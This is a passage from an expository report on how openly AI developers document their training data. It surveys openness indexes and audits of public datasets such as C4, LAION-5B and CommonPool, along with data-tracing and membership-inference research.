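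Projects that borrowed from each other also created legal problems. The makers of Baize, a dataset of conversations ChatGPT had held with itself, allowed only research use. Liesenfeld and colleagues found Baize material in several popular systems, including the Falcon models, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi advertised for research and commercial use. A business that used Falcon commercially could have broken Baize's licence without knowing it.

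### BloomZ and Llama 2

A year later, two of the three researchers examined a larger sample of 40 text generators and 6 image generators that their makers described as open. In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) added the model card as a 14th feature and added up the ratings, counting open as 1 point, partial as 0.5 and closed as 0.

They illustrated the method with BloomZ, from the research collaboration BigScience, and Llama 2, from Meta. Both models were supposed to be open source.

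| Feature | BloomZ | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Code for training, tuning and running the model | Scripts for running the model |
| Pretraining data | Detailed documentation | "A new mix of data from publicly available sources" |
| Data for tuning behaviour | A documented public collection of prompts | Over a million human comparisons, undisclosed |
| Weights | Freely available | Available on request |
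| Data sheet | Yes | No |
| Peer-reviewed papers | Several | None known |
| Licence | Open source for the code; restricts harmful uses of the weights | Meta's own; restricts harmful uses |

BloomZ's peer-reviewed papers include one on its fine-tuning method and one estimating the carbon emissions from training. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse concluded that Llama 2 was at best an open-weight model. They thought Meta had worded its sentence about the training data to limit its legal exposure. They had no evidence from inside Meta for this, but the sentence doesn't help anyone check the data.

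The comparison also shows that how open a model appears depends on the choice of label. BloomZ's licence forbids some uses of the weights, so a strict reading of the G7's 2026 scheme would put it in the bottom category, "Weights Available", alongside Llama 2, even though BloomZ's code and data are published.

In the full sample, OLMo (from the Allen Institute), BloomZ and AmberChat ranked highest, while models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere ranked low. For roughly the bottom third of the text generators, developers released little beyond the weights, and for most of the bottom half, they described the training data only in generic terms. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse wrote that peer-reviewed papers seemed to have "almost completely fallen out of fashion", so the absence of papers in 2023 had not been only a matter of timing. Developers instead announced models in blog posts,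 with tables of benchmark scores that looked scientific but had not been peer reviewed.

Among the six image generators, only Stable Diffusion did well. Outsiders could audit its training images, and they found pornography and harmful stereotypes. Licences for image models often forbid harmful uses, while those for text models usually allow anything. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse suggest that the audit findings made developers of image models more careful about licensing, though they also mention a simpler explanation, that copyright violations are easier to spot in pictures.

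### The European index

The Radboud project is now a public website, the European Open Source AI Index, whose version of 27 August 2026 lists 123 systems, apparently from most open to least. YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in Beijing, is first, followed by Apertus, BloomZ and Olmo 3. The best-known Chinese models are much lower, with DeepSeek V3.2 at 74th, Kimi K2.5 at 82nd, GLM-5 at 88th and Qwen at 118th. Gaps of a few places mean little because many systems must tie. The index gives each of about a dozen features one of three ratings, which allows fewer than thirty different totals.

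The inheritance problem of 2023 appears in the same list, where at least 18 of the systems are other organisations' models built on Meta's Llama weights. For example, the Allen Institute can release the data it used to tune one of them, Tülu, but not the text Meta used to train the base model.

Lumo, a chatbot from the Swiss privacy company Proton, ranks last in the index. When the index's staff accused Proton of open-washing, the company replied that Lumo is not a model but a service that uses open models, which its privacy policy names. Proton is right about the distinction, but a person using such a service cannot tell from an answer which model wrote it, and the index lists Lumo's base model as undisclosed.

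The index rates data twice, once for the base model and once for the version that users talk to. In each case the raters ask whether the developer has comprehensively documented the sources and made them available. In practice the standard is looser. Blankvoort (2026), in *Assessing data transparency*, a guide on the index's own site, distinguishes four things that a developer might publish:

- a list of sources, which helps people whose work may have been copied;
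- the exact mixture, which helps researchers understand a model's results;
- the filtering method, which helps people who want to repeat the work;
- the full dataset, which helps people who want to build on it.

Any one of these is enough for a satisfactory rating, so a model can be rated open even if nobody outside the developer can search its data for test questions. Blankvoort warns readers about this and advises them to check a model's data themselves. He also writes that developers often claim full openness while hiding some of the models and datasets used to build a release.

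### Company scores

Researchers at Stanford and other American universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose about their models, both open and closed. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models. Thirty-four questions are about the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 are about the model itself, including its tests and risks, and 36 are about how people use it and how the company responds to misuse. Two people scored every answer independently and agreed on 89%.

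The 13 companies scored an average of about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Among the five companies with open-weight flagship models, IBM and the Israeli company AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are much better known, averaged 30. Those three averaged less than the full group of 13, most of which keep their weights secret.

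The scores for particular topics are more informative about safety than the totals. Each percentage below is the share of a topic's five questions that a company answered adequately.

| Company | Weights | Total (of 100) | Properties of the data | Risks | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 95 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 66 | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Anthropic | Closed | 46 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
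| OpenAI | Closed | 35 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | Open | 32 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | Open | 31 | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba | Open | 26 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each scored one point for data properties because they disclosed how much data they used. None of them adequately described the languages or subjects it covered. Anthropic and OpenAI scored nothing for data properties but did far better on risks and mitigations. People who download Alibaba's model can therefore experiment on it freely but learn almost nothing about which dangers the company considered. Anthropic and OpenAI report a good deal about the dangers, though readers have to take most of it on trust.

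Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, which help to sell a model. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Three published evidence on whether their safeguards worked. Only IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests, and no company released the equivalent for tests of its safeguards.

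No company adequately disclosed train-test overlap.

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that competition discourages them from describing their computing. Google also cited security, saying that details of its training data could help people plant harmful material in it. IBM faces the same pressures but earned every point on data. It also published a breakdown of the $10 million it spent on the model, including $4 million for processing data. Wan and colleagues conclude that the differences between companies come mostly from how much each one cares about transparency. But IBM advertises trustworthy data to its business customers, so its openness may owe more to its market than to its principles. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

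The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the 17-point drop is not a reliable measure of growing secrecy, because the researchers rewrote the questions and the set of companies changed. Fifty-five questions were new and only nine stayed exactly the same. They deliberately made some of the revised questions harder. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 with any clear description of several of its model's capabilities, even an incomplete one, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Low scorers such as xAI and Alibaba also appeared for the first time.

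The nine unchanged questions provide better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data, 1.2 trillion tokens, in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta had said that it trained on 16,000 processors of a particular type, but a year later it gave only the type. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, 74% of the companies contacted for the 2024 edition submitted reports, compared with 30% for 2025. Some decline therefore looks real, but its size is unknown.

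### From one release to the next

A fairer way to look for a decline is to apply the same questions to successive models from the same developer. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, October 2026) did this for 41 releases from 17 model families, using 24 of the Transparency Index's questions that bear on pretraining. A release here can be one model or several that share a report.

The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.2 out of 24, and the 14 releases with substantial access to data and code averaged 16.1. The highest open-weight score was 10, and the lowest in the other group was 14. Some of that gap is circular, because Islam and Zaman used the availability of data and code both to sort the releases and to award points. The open-weight developers disclosed fairly uniform information. For all 27 releases, they described the stages of training, and for 23 they gave the amount of data.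 They released no training code and gave no complete breakdown of the data by subject.

Ten families had more than one release, which gave 24 comparisons between a model and its successor. The score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed level in seven. DeepSeek's first three releases scored 6, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3. With V3, DeepSeek's documents no longer gave an adequate account of how it had processed the data. The documents for the next release also omitted the number and type of processors, and those for V4-Flash, in 2026, omitted which earlier models it derived from. They still gave the amount of data, the stages of training and the purpose of each stage.

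Disclosure fell in 11 comparisons and rose in six, which is weak evidence of a general decline. A fair coin tossed 17 times lands heads 11 or more times about one time in six, and the comparisons are not independent, since several come from the same company. The data do show that disclosure does not reliably improve as developers gain experience. That result is more useful for checking a model, because it means that good documentation for one version is no reason to expect it for the next.

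A level score can also hide changes. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but six of the 24 answers differed:

| Met by Olmo 3 but not OLMo 2 | Met by OLMo 2 but not Olmo 3 |
|---|---|
| Name of the web crawler and how sites can opt out | Amount of computation in the final training run |
| Composition of the data by subject | Who supplied the computing power |
| Number and type of processors | Which other models it derives from |

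The breakdown by subject is valuable to a safety researcher, and few developers provide one. But the question about other models matters too, because much of Olmo 3's midtraining text came from them. The missing figure for computation matters less than it may seem, because readers can approximate it from the Allen Institute's cost estimate, which implies roughly 1.4 million processor-hours for the larger Olmo 3.

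Meta's Llama models show a developer becoming vaguer about one subject in particular, the sources of its data.

| Model | What Meta said about the sources | Score (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | Seven named sources: Common Crawl 67%, C4 (a cleaned version of Common Crawl) 15%, GitHub, Wikipedia and books 4.5% each, scientific preprints 2.5%, Stack Exchange 2% | 10 |
| Llama 2 | A new mix of publicly available sources | 6 |
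| Llama 3.1 | Four broad categories: general knowledge 50%, mathematics and reasoning 25%, code 17%, other languages 8% | 8 |

A researcher could have used the list for Llama 1 to gather similar material and look through it, but the description of Llama 2 has too little detail for this. For Llama 3.1, Meta again explained in detail how it cleaned and filtered the text, so the score partly recovered, but the four categories do not identify where any of the text came from. Meta scored 2, then 1, then 0 on the seven questions about how a developer acquires its data. It published no technical report for Llama 4, as Wan and colleagues note, and its score in their index fell from 60 to 31.

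Over the same period, Meta gave more people access to the weights. It had offered Llama 1 to researchers, while people could get Llama 2 by filling in a form. A survey of weights alone would therefore have shown Meta becoming more open during the period when it stopped naming its data sources.

Islam and Zaman qualify the "losses" they report. They looked at the documents available in 2026, so older models had had longer to accumulate them. They also counted an earlier report towards a later model only if the developer stated that it still applied. Some of the lost points may therefore belong to developers that changed nothing but did not restate their earlier documentation, and an outsider can't tell whether those developers kept or abandoned a practice. Islam and Zaman recommend that each release state which parts of the earlier documentation still hold, which would take perhaps a page.

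ChatGPT proposed the initial ratings and both researchers checked all of them, but the second worked from the first one's records and might have been influenced by them. So they could not report how often two independent raters would agree, whereas the Transparency Index does.

### How the scoring shapes the results

All these surveys score documents. The raters do not rerun the filters or search the data, so a developer that described its filters falsely would earn the same point as one that described them honestly. For a safety claim, a high score means that there is something to check, but not that anyone has checked it.

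Surveys can also understate how open a model is. One of the Transparency Index's questions is whether a third party has direct access to the training data, and a developer earns the point by naming one. All 41 releases in Islam and Zaman's study failed because no developer had named a specific outside organisation. These included Olmo 3, whose training data anyone can download.

To pass on train-test overlap, a developer must report the overlap for every capability test whose results it publishes. None of the 41 releases passed. Meta had checked Llama 3.1's training data for eight-token sequences that also appeared in test questions, and had published the results for important benchmarks. Because it left some tests out, it scored zero, the same as a company that had reported nothing. The developers of the fully open models also scored zero, although outsiders can search their data and measure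 the overlap themselves. The surveys therefore show only that no developer has reported overlap completely.

The surveys also weight every item equally, which is simple but hard to defend. In the Transparency Index, a company gets one point for disclosing train-test overlap and one for publishing an organisation chart. Some items are linked, so a single statement can earn several points. In Islam and Zaman's study, Microsoft's Phi models scored 5, then 9, then 7, largely because Phi 3 gained all four points on a set of linked questions about customer data and licensed data, and Phi 4 lost them. Developers can earn points on such questions by stating that they used no data of that kind, so a sentence or two may explain most of the change in scores.

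No weighting of openness criteria would suit everyone. *Weighting Openness Criteria Across Different AI Domains* (Kalra, 2025), another guide from the European index, points out that a researcher trying to reproduce a result needs the data and code, whereas a musician mostly wants to know whose work the developer used. The weighting can change a score considerably. The *Openness Index Methodology* from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gives up to 18 points, six of them for releasing model weights under a licence without meaningful limits. A developer that did this and disclosed nothing else would get 33%. On the 2024 Radboud scale, the same release would get two points for the model weights and at most one for the licence, for a score of at most 21%. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse predicted that companies would lobby for the easiest items to count most, and model weights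 are the easiest item for a company that wants people to use its model.

A company's effort also affects its score. Seven of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index wrote their own reports, and they averaged 54. The other six, for which the researchers searched public documents, averaged 25. Companies could also contest their draft scores, which raised the average by almost 10 points and AI21 Labs' score by 19. To find out whether the seven were more open, Wan and colleagues looked at six items that anyone can check, such as published weights or a change log. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of the six and the others 3.5. The seven are probably more open, but the difference is much smaller than the gap in total scores. The rest of that gap probably comes from companies answering questions that outsiders could not.

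This may also help explain why the two main indexes rank IBM so differently. IBM has the highest score ever in the Transparency Index, but its Granite model is 71st of 123 in the European index, three places above DeepSeek V3.2. AI21 Labs is third in the Transparency Index and 87th in the European one. The indexes assessed different versions of both companies' models. Their criteria differ too, since much of the Transparency Index concerns company policies, while the European raters mainly look for materials that outsiders can use.

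Positions in the European index are not very stable either. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked 28th of 120 in the December 2025 version, and the same model ranked 46 places lower in the August 2026 version. The August page no longer lists software packages or access through an API, the interface for other programs, among its features. This may explain part of the drop, because DeepSeek offers an API.

The surveys are also incomplete, because new models appear faster than people can rate them. The Transparency Index left out universities and non-profits, so it does not cover Olmo 3 or Apertus. Islam and Zaman included only models with a technical report or an equivalent, which probably excluded some of the worst-documented models and made their averages look better than those of the field as a whole. None of these surveys covers Kimi K3, from July 2026, although the European index was updating its list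 in late August.

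## Audits of training datasets that were published

When a dataset is public, outsiders can check what is in it and whether its filters worked, which surveys of documentation cannot show. Some of the most detailed checks concern C4, a collection of web text, and LAION-5B and CommonPool, two collections of captioned web images. The makers of all three drew on Common Crawl, the web archive that also supplied most of Olmo 3's text.

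### C4 and its list of banned words

Google researchers built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot and trained the T5 model on it. They published the scripts for building it, but running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues put copies of the corpus online and described its contents in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021).

C4's largest single source was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, and Google translates such patents by machine. Some patents were old paper documents, and the software that read the scans made errors. C4's makers had tried to keep only natural English, so including this text was a sizeable failure. US military websites, an unexpected source, supplied 34 million words, or about 0.02% of the corpus.

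Dodge and colleagues also searched C4 for text from benchmark tests, ignoring differences in capitals and punctuation. The XSum test asks a model to summarise a news article in a sentence. C4 contained 15.5% of the reference summaries, which a model trained on C4 could have copied. The QNLI test asks a model to decide whether a sentence answers a question. C4 contained 53.6% of the sentences but only 1.8% of the questions. The sentences come from Wikipedia and don't reveal the answers, so the larger figure is less worrying. These figures exclude reworded copies.

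With public training data, researchers can also correct test scores for overlap between the tests and the data. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) checked 12 tests for 13-word sequences that also appeared in the training text. In nine of the tests, fewer than 0.3% of the items overlapped. The researchers then scored their models again without the overlapping items, and also trained on text with the overlap removed.

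C4's last filter deleted every page that contained a word on a list of "bad" words. Someone had originally compiled the list to stop a search engine from suggesting offensive terms. The filter cut the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 deleted pages by topic and found that only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. They also used a program trained on tweets to estimate which variety of English each page was written in:

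| Most likely variety of English | Share of pages the word list removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

A program trained on tweets may misjudge web pages, but the gap is too wide to dismiss for that reason. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were also especially likely to be deleted. The researchers read a small sample of the deleted pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless.

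Dodge and colleagues could measure the word list's effect on African American English only because they had the pages from before filtering. The finished corpus alone would have shown that the dialect was rare (0.07% of pages), but not that the word list was partly responsible. Similarly, if a developer says it removed dangerous material from its training data but publishes only what was left, outsiders can look for dangerous pages that the filter missed, but they cannot see which harmless pages it deleted.

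### LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B in 2022. It is a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with the website's description of the image. Users have to download the images from the original sites. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained it on parts of the list.

*Multimodal datasets* (Birhane and Prabhu, 2021) found depictions of rape, pornography and racist slurs in LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared LAION-400M with the English part of LAION-5B by running 16 million captions through a program that scores text for hate and aggression. The program flagged 0.298% of the captions from LAION-400M and 0.344% of those from LAION-5B, an increase of at least 12% after allowing for sampling error.

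Birhane and colleagues concluded that hateful content gets worse as datasets grow. Their numbers are consistent with this, but LAION had also loosened the filter that checked whether a caption matched its image, and the researchers acknowledge that this may explain part of the increase. The count also depends on what the program used to detect hate classifies as hateful. It gave a score of 0.9 out of 1 to a headline claiming that Joe Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which some readers would call partisan instead. The evidence is firmer that LAION's filter for explicit content missed captions describing sexual violence against women when the images were inoffensive, because it checked only the images.

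Some people in the field also suspected that LAION-5B contained images of child sexual abuse, but they had only anecdotes. The law forbids researchers to look for such images. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023), of the Stanford Internet Observatory, found a way to check without viewing them. He described the search to Hendrix (2023) in the interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. He sent suspicious links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image and compares its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the image, with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view this material, checked the matches. Thiel then looked for images that resembled the confirmed ones and repeated the process. He also compared fingerprints in LAION's own files with a list from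 the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

Thiel found 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse in the dataset, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. About 30% of the links he checked no longer worked, so developers who had downloaded the images earlier probably had more. Thiel told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the actual number was two to five times what he had found.

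LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) says it compared fingerprints of its images and links with 16.2 million from two child-protection organisations, along with others from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links. LAION calls this an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but it is an upper bound only for images that those organisations had already catalogued. This kind of fingerprint also changes completely if the image file is altered at all, so the comparison would have missed edited copies, and the full number is unknown.

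Anyone who compares a cleaned public dataset with the old version can see which links were removed, and a list of deleted links to abuse images would help people find those images. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other links at the same time, mostly to adult material, so that the few thousand links to abuse images were hard to pick out. People who still hold the old version can delete every link that is absent from the new one without learning which were illegal.

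The models were harder to fix. Thiel wanted websites to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures, and estimated that there were thousands of them. The company Runway later removed the original from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), but this did not remove copies elsewhere. It is also unclear how much the illegal images had affected the model. According to the Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, they probably had some influence, but a model can also combine what it has separately learned about children and about sexual activity. Deleting the illegal images would therefore not have been enough to make the model safe.

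### Personal data in CommonPool

A random sample would have been almost useless for Thiel's purpose. Sampling one in every thousand LAION-5B links would have turned up about two of the 2,236 that LAION later removed. Sampling works much better for common problems, and personal information is very common on the web.

DataComp CommonPool, released in April 2023, contains 12.8 billion links to images with their captions. It overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. The researchers who made it warned that it very probably contained sensitive data and supplied a download program that blurs faces unless the user turns this off. They intended the dataset for academic research, but its licence permits commercial use.

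In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues examined a random 0.1% of the set, or 12.8 million links. By then about a fifth of the images would no longer download. They used software to flag likely personal information and checked the results by eye, because the software often mistook random numbers for bank account or identity numbers. They found credit cards with their security codes, passports, driving licences, and captions that gave children's names and health conditions.

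To estimate the number of résumés, the researchers searched the sample for words such as "curriculum vitae" and found 3,634 images. Of these, 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that did not look fake. For 168 of those, they found an online profile or news story that matched the document in at least three details, such as a job title or a graduation year. Scaling this up to the whole set, with a margin for sampling error, gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 résumés of real people. The true number is probably higher, since the search missed some résumés and some applicants have no public profile.

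The researchers tested CommonPool's face blurring on 100,000 random images. Amazon's face detector found a face in 1,445 images where CommonPool's detector had found none. They checked all 1,445 and found that 854 showed real people, while the rest were drawings or false detections. At that rate, the blurring misses real faces in 100 to 119 million images in the full dataset. Most of the missed faces were smaller than 20 by 20 pixels, too small to recognise easily, but many were clear.

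CommonPool's makers had disclosed that the detector they used to hide faces found only about 91% of them, slightly fewer than Amazon's did. Because Hong and colleagues had the images, they could also see that 52 of the 854 exposed pictures came with a name and 48 showed a young child. They argue that under European privacy law a company that trained on CommonPool would be processing personal data, even though the images were already public and the makers had tried to hide the faces.

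### Chinese web text in 2026

Auditing text now takes much less time. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much spam, pornography and gambling material a corpus contained from a 0.25% sample. They ran the algorithm that developers use to build a model's vocabulary, which repeatedly joins characters that often occur together. Phrases that spammers repeat thousands of times end up as single tokens. A language model then used web search results to sort each token into a category. In a test against a full corpus, the sample gave category totals with an error of about 4% and took less than a hundredth of the time.

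They applied this to 11 public collections of Chinese text, some of which were the Chinese parts of multilingual sets. What they call pollution made up 83% of the tokens they counted in OSCAR and 25% in mC4, a multilingual version of C4. It was below 1% in five collections whose makers had selected or filtered Chinese text more carefully. In Common Crawl itself, the figure was 35% for the 2024 snapshot and 80% for the 2026 snapshot.

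These percentages overstate how polluted the text is. Zhang and colleagues counted only tokens of three or more Chinese characters, while most everyday Chinese words have one or two. Spam uses many long stock phrases, so it makes up a larger share of the long tokens than of the text. They also counted the name of a popular video game and the phrase "watch online" as pollution. The comparison between collections is more reliable than the absolute figures, and it shows that careful filtering makes a large difference.

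### Searching a corpus and tracing an answer

Reading trillions of words for every search would take too long, so researchers build an index first. One kind, a suffix array, lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that begins there. To find a phrase, a computer checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats the process on the remaining half. With 4.6 trillion positions, this takes about 42 steps.

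The Allen Institute used such an index to build OLMoTrace, which links a model's answer to matching passages in its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it works. The program finds the longest passages in the answer that also appear word for word in the data. To pick out the interesting ones, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each passage:

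*P*(passage) = *p*(*t*₁) × *p*(*t*₂) × … × *p*(*t*ₙ)

Here *p*(*t*) is the share of tokens in the training data that are *t*. A low result means the passage is long, its words are unusual, or both. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average length in testing, the program keeps the 23 passages with the lowest results. It retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks them by relevance to the conversation. The search covers data from every stage of training, including the examples used to tune behaviour, and takes about 4.5 seconds.

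When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user could open a web page in the training data that contained the same words and judge whether the page was reliable. When OLMo solved a competition math problem, OLMoTrace found one step of the calculation word for word in the post-training data, so the model may have memorized that step rather than worked it out.

A match proves that the passage was in the training data, but Liu and colleagues warn that it does not prove the model wrote the sentence because of that document. Thousands of other pages mention the Space Needle, and the model might well have written the same thing without this document. Methods for estimating how much a single document influenced an answer need too much computation to use on trillions of tokens.

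Statistical patterns in training data are weak evidence of what caused a model's behavior. Dodge and colleagues tested a model descended from T5 and found that it associated Jewish people with good qualities more often than it did Arab people. In C4, the dataset used to train T5, 73% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 66% near "Arab". The model's bias may well come from this text, but the researchers acknowledge that they had not shown this. Showing it would have required changing the text and retraining the model.

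Finding no match proves even less. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that after researchers renamed the variables in computer code, OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival tool on passages longer than 15 tokens, because each new name interrupted the match. A model that paraphrases its source would defeat an exact search in the same way.

### What the audits imply about secret data

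Thiel suspects that image generators with secret training data have the same problems to varying degrees. This is a reasonable guess, since the web is the obvious place for any developer to get billions of images or pages. There is also some direct evidence for text. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the longest Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary were phrases from pornography, gambling sites and scams. OpenAI must have built the vocabulary from text that contained these phrases, although it may have cleaned its training text more thoroughly.

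Estimating how bad the problems are is much harder. Birhane and colleagues calculated that applying the smaller LAION set's rate of hateful captions to the larger set would have predicted at most 7.1 million such captions. The real figure was at least 7.9 million, even though the same organisation had built both sets from the same archive. The Chinese collections differ far more, from 0.5% to 83%, and a secret corpus could fall anywhere in that range or outside it.

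Some faults are easier to infer than others. A company can remove most pornography if it wants to, and many probably do. Personal information is harder to remove because it takes so many forms. CommonPool's makers tried and still missed a great deal of it, and any large web corpus very likely contains some. Filters also introduce faults, as C4's word list did, so a company that filters its data heavily may have less pornography but exclude more of some groups' writing. Outsiders cannot tell which harmless pages a secret filter has deleted, and the company may not have checked.

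### The penalty for publishing

LAION lost its dataset for eight months and received terrible publicity because it had let people inspect the data. A company that kept the same images on private servers would have avoided both. Thiel told Hendrix that newer versions of Stable Diffusion had improved in some respects, but that their makers had disclosed less about the training. A developer could easily conclude from this that secrecy is safer, particularly as publishing a dataset also helps copyright owners find grounds to sue.

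Hong and colleagues considered whether their audit might make developers more secretive, and replied that developers were already secretive. That doesn't address the concern, because developers who still publish their training data could stop. But nobody has measured how much audits contribute to secrecy compared with the fear of copyright lawsuits.

LAION defends publication by arguing that anyone can inspect an open dataset and help improve it. Its own cleaned version is one example. Another comes from BabyLM, a competition to train small models on about as many words as a child hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that outside researchers found racist and sexualised text in the competition's published corpus, which was meant to be suitable for children, and that the organisers then released a cleaned version. Only the company that holds a secret corpus can find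 and correct similar faults in it, and it has little reason to tell anyone whose model or personal data they affected.

This defence is valid, but correction can be slow. Birhane and Prabhu published their warning about LAION-400M before LAION-5B came out. 404 Media reported that LAION's leaders had discussed as early as 2021 whether their data might contain child abuse images. LAION did filter for such images using keywords and its own software, but Thiel said it could have removed every catalogued image before release with help from a child-protection organisation.

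Auditors could make publishing a dataset less risky by telling its makers what they found before telling the press, as researchers usually do with security flaws in software. LAION complained that it learned of the Stanford findings from a Bloomberg journalist the day before the report appeared, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Earlier notice would have let LAION withdraw the links sooner.

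Companies with secret data could also run some of the same checks. LAION compared its files with the lists of known abuse images without anyone having to look at a picture, and a company could do the same without making its data public. It could then publish the number of matches and name the lists it used, although outsiders would still have to trust that it had searched the right data.

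## Attempts to infer hidden training data from the model

People outside the company cannot search an undisclosed training corpus, but anyone with the model's weights can examine them for traces left by training. Developers also usually publish the vocabulary into which a model splits text. Researchers have used both to try to infer whether a particular text was in the training data or what mixture of sources the developer used.

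### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) tried it on programs that sort records into categories. One of the datasets held hospital discharge records, so learning that someone's record was in it would reveal that the person had been a patient.

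For a language model, the test relies on the fact that training on a text makes the text more probable. A researcher runs a text *d* of *n* tokens through the model and averages the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the actual tokens:

*L*(*d*) = (1/*n*) × [log *p*(*t*₁) + log *p*(*t*₂) + … + log *p*(*t*ₙ)]

Each probability takes account of the tokens before it. A high *L* may mean that the text was in the training data, or only that the text is easy to predict, as a standard contract would be. Stronger tests therefore subtract a baseline, which is the same average from a reference model trained without the text:

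score(*d*) = *L*(*d*) in the target model − *L*(*d*) in the reference model

This removes most of the effect of the text's difficulty. The researcher then flags every text whose score exceeds some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the texts that were in the training data, but also produces more false alarms.

Early results were misleadingly good because researchers often used older articles as members (texts in the training data) and articles from after the model's cutoff date as non-members, so a test could succeed just by telling old from new. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the tests barely beat guessing in most settings on models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They attributed this to huge datasets combined with few passes through them, and to the fuzzy boundary between texts inside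 and outside the data. *CheckMIABench* (2026) avoided the date problem by comparing texts that came before a certain point in a model's training with texts that came after it. On models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, no test's overall accuracy was significantly better than chance.

Those tests might have failed because they used little compute. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) gave the method far more by training over 4,000 reference models on random parts of the C4 corpus. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. When they trained the target models in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the AUC stayed below 0.7 and was 0.553 for the largest model, which had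 a billion parameters. Repeating data raised the AUC. For one small model, it rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when they made two passes through half the data instead of one pass through all of it.

### An experiment with a near-perfect baseline

The best evidence so far comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), who used the full release of OLMo 2 1B in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the model's midtraining on 50 billion tokens in the original order, but replaced a tiny part of the data with 7,814 documents of their own. Each document had a partner from a similar source, of similar length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which of the two went in. The reference model was the Allen Institute's original run, which had the same data apart from the replacements, a closer baseline than any real investigator could have.

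For documents that were new to the model and went in once, insertion made each token about 2% more probable on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so training clearly left a trace. But the gains varied so much between documents that the trace rarely identified any one of them:

| Test | Members caught when 1% of non-members raise a false alarm |
|---|---|
| No reference model | At most 1.6% |
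| Near-perfect reference model | 3.8% |
| The same, adjusted for the noise in each document's score | 8.8% |
| Near-perfect reference, posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, with their own threshold | 52% |
| Near-perfect reference, scientific papers inserted four times | 41% |
| Near-perfect reference, scientific papers inserted eight times | 79% |

The figures for repeated papers are rough, because each rests on about a hundred pairs. They are still encouraging for anyone looking for leaked benchmark questions, since popular benchmarks probably appear in many places on the web. Banaei and colleagues also put both models through the full post-training recipe, and 89% of the average effect remained.

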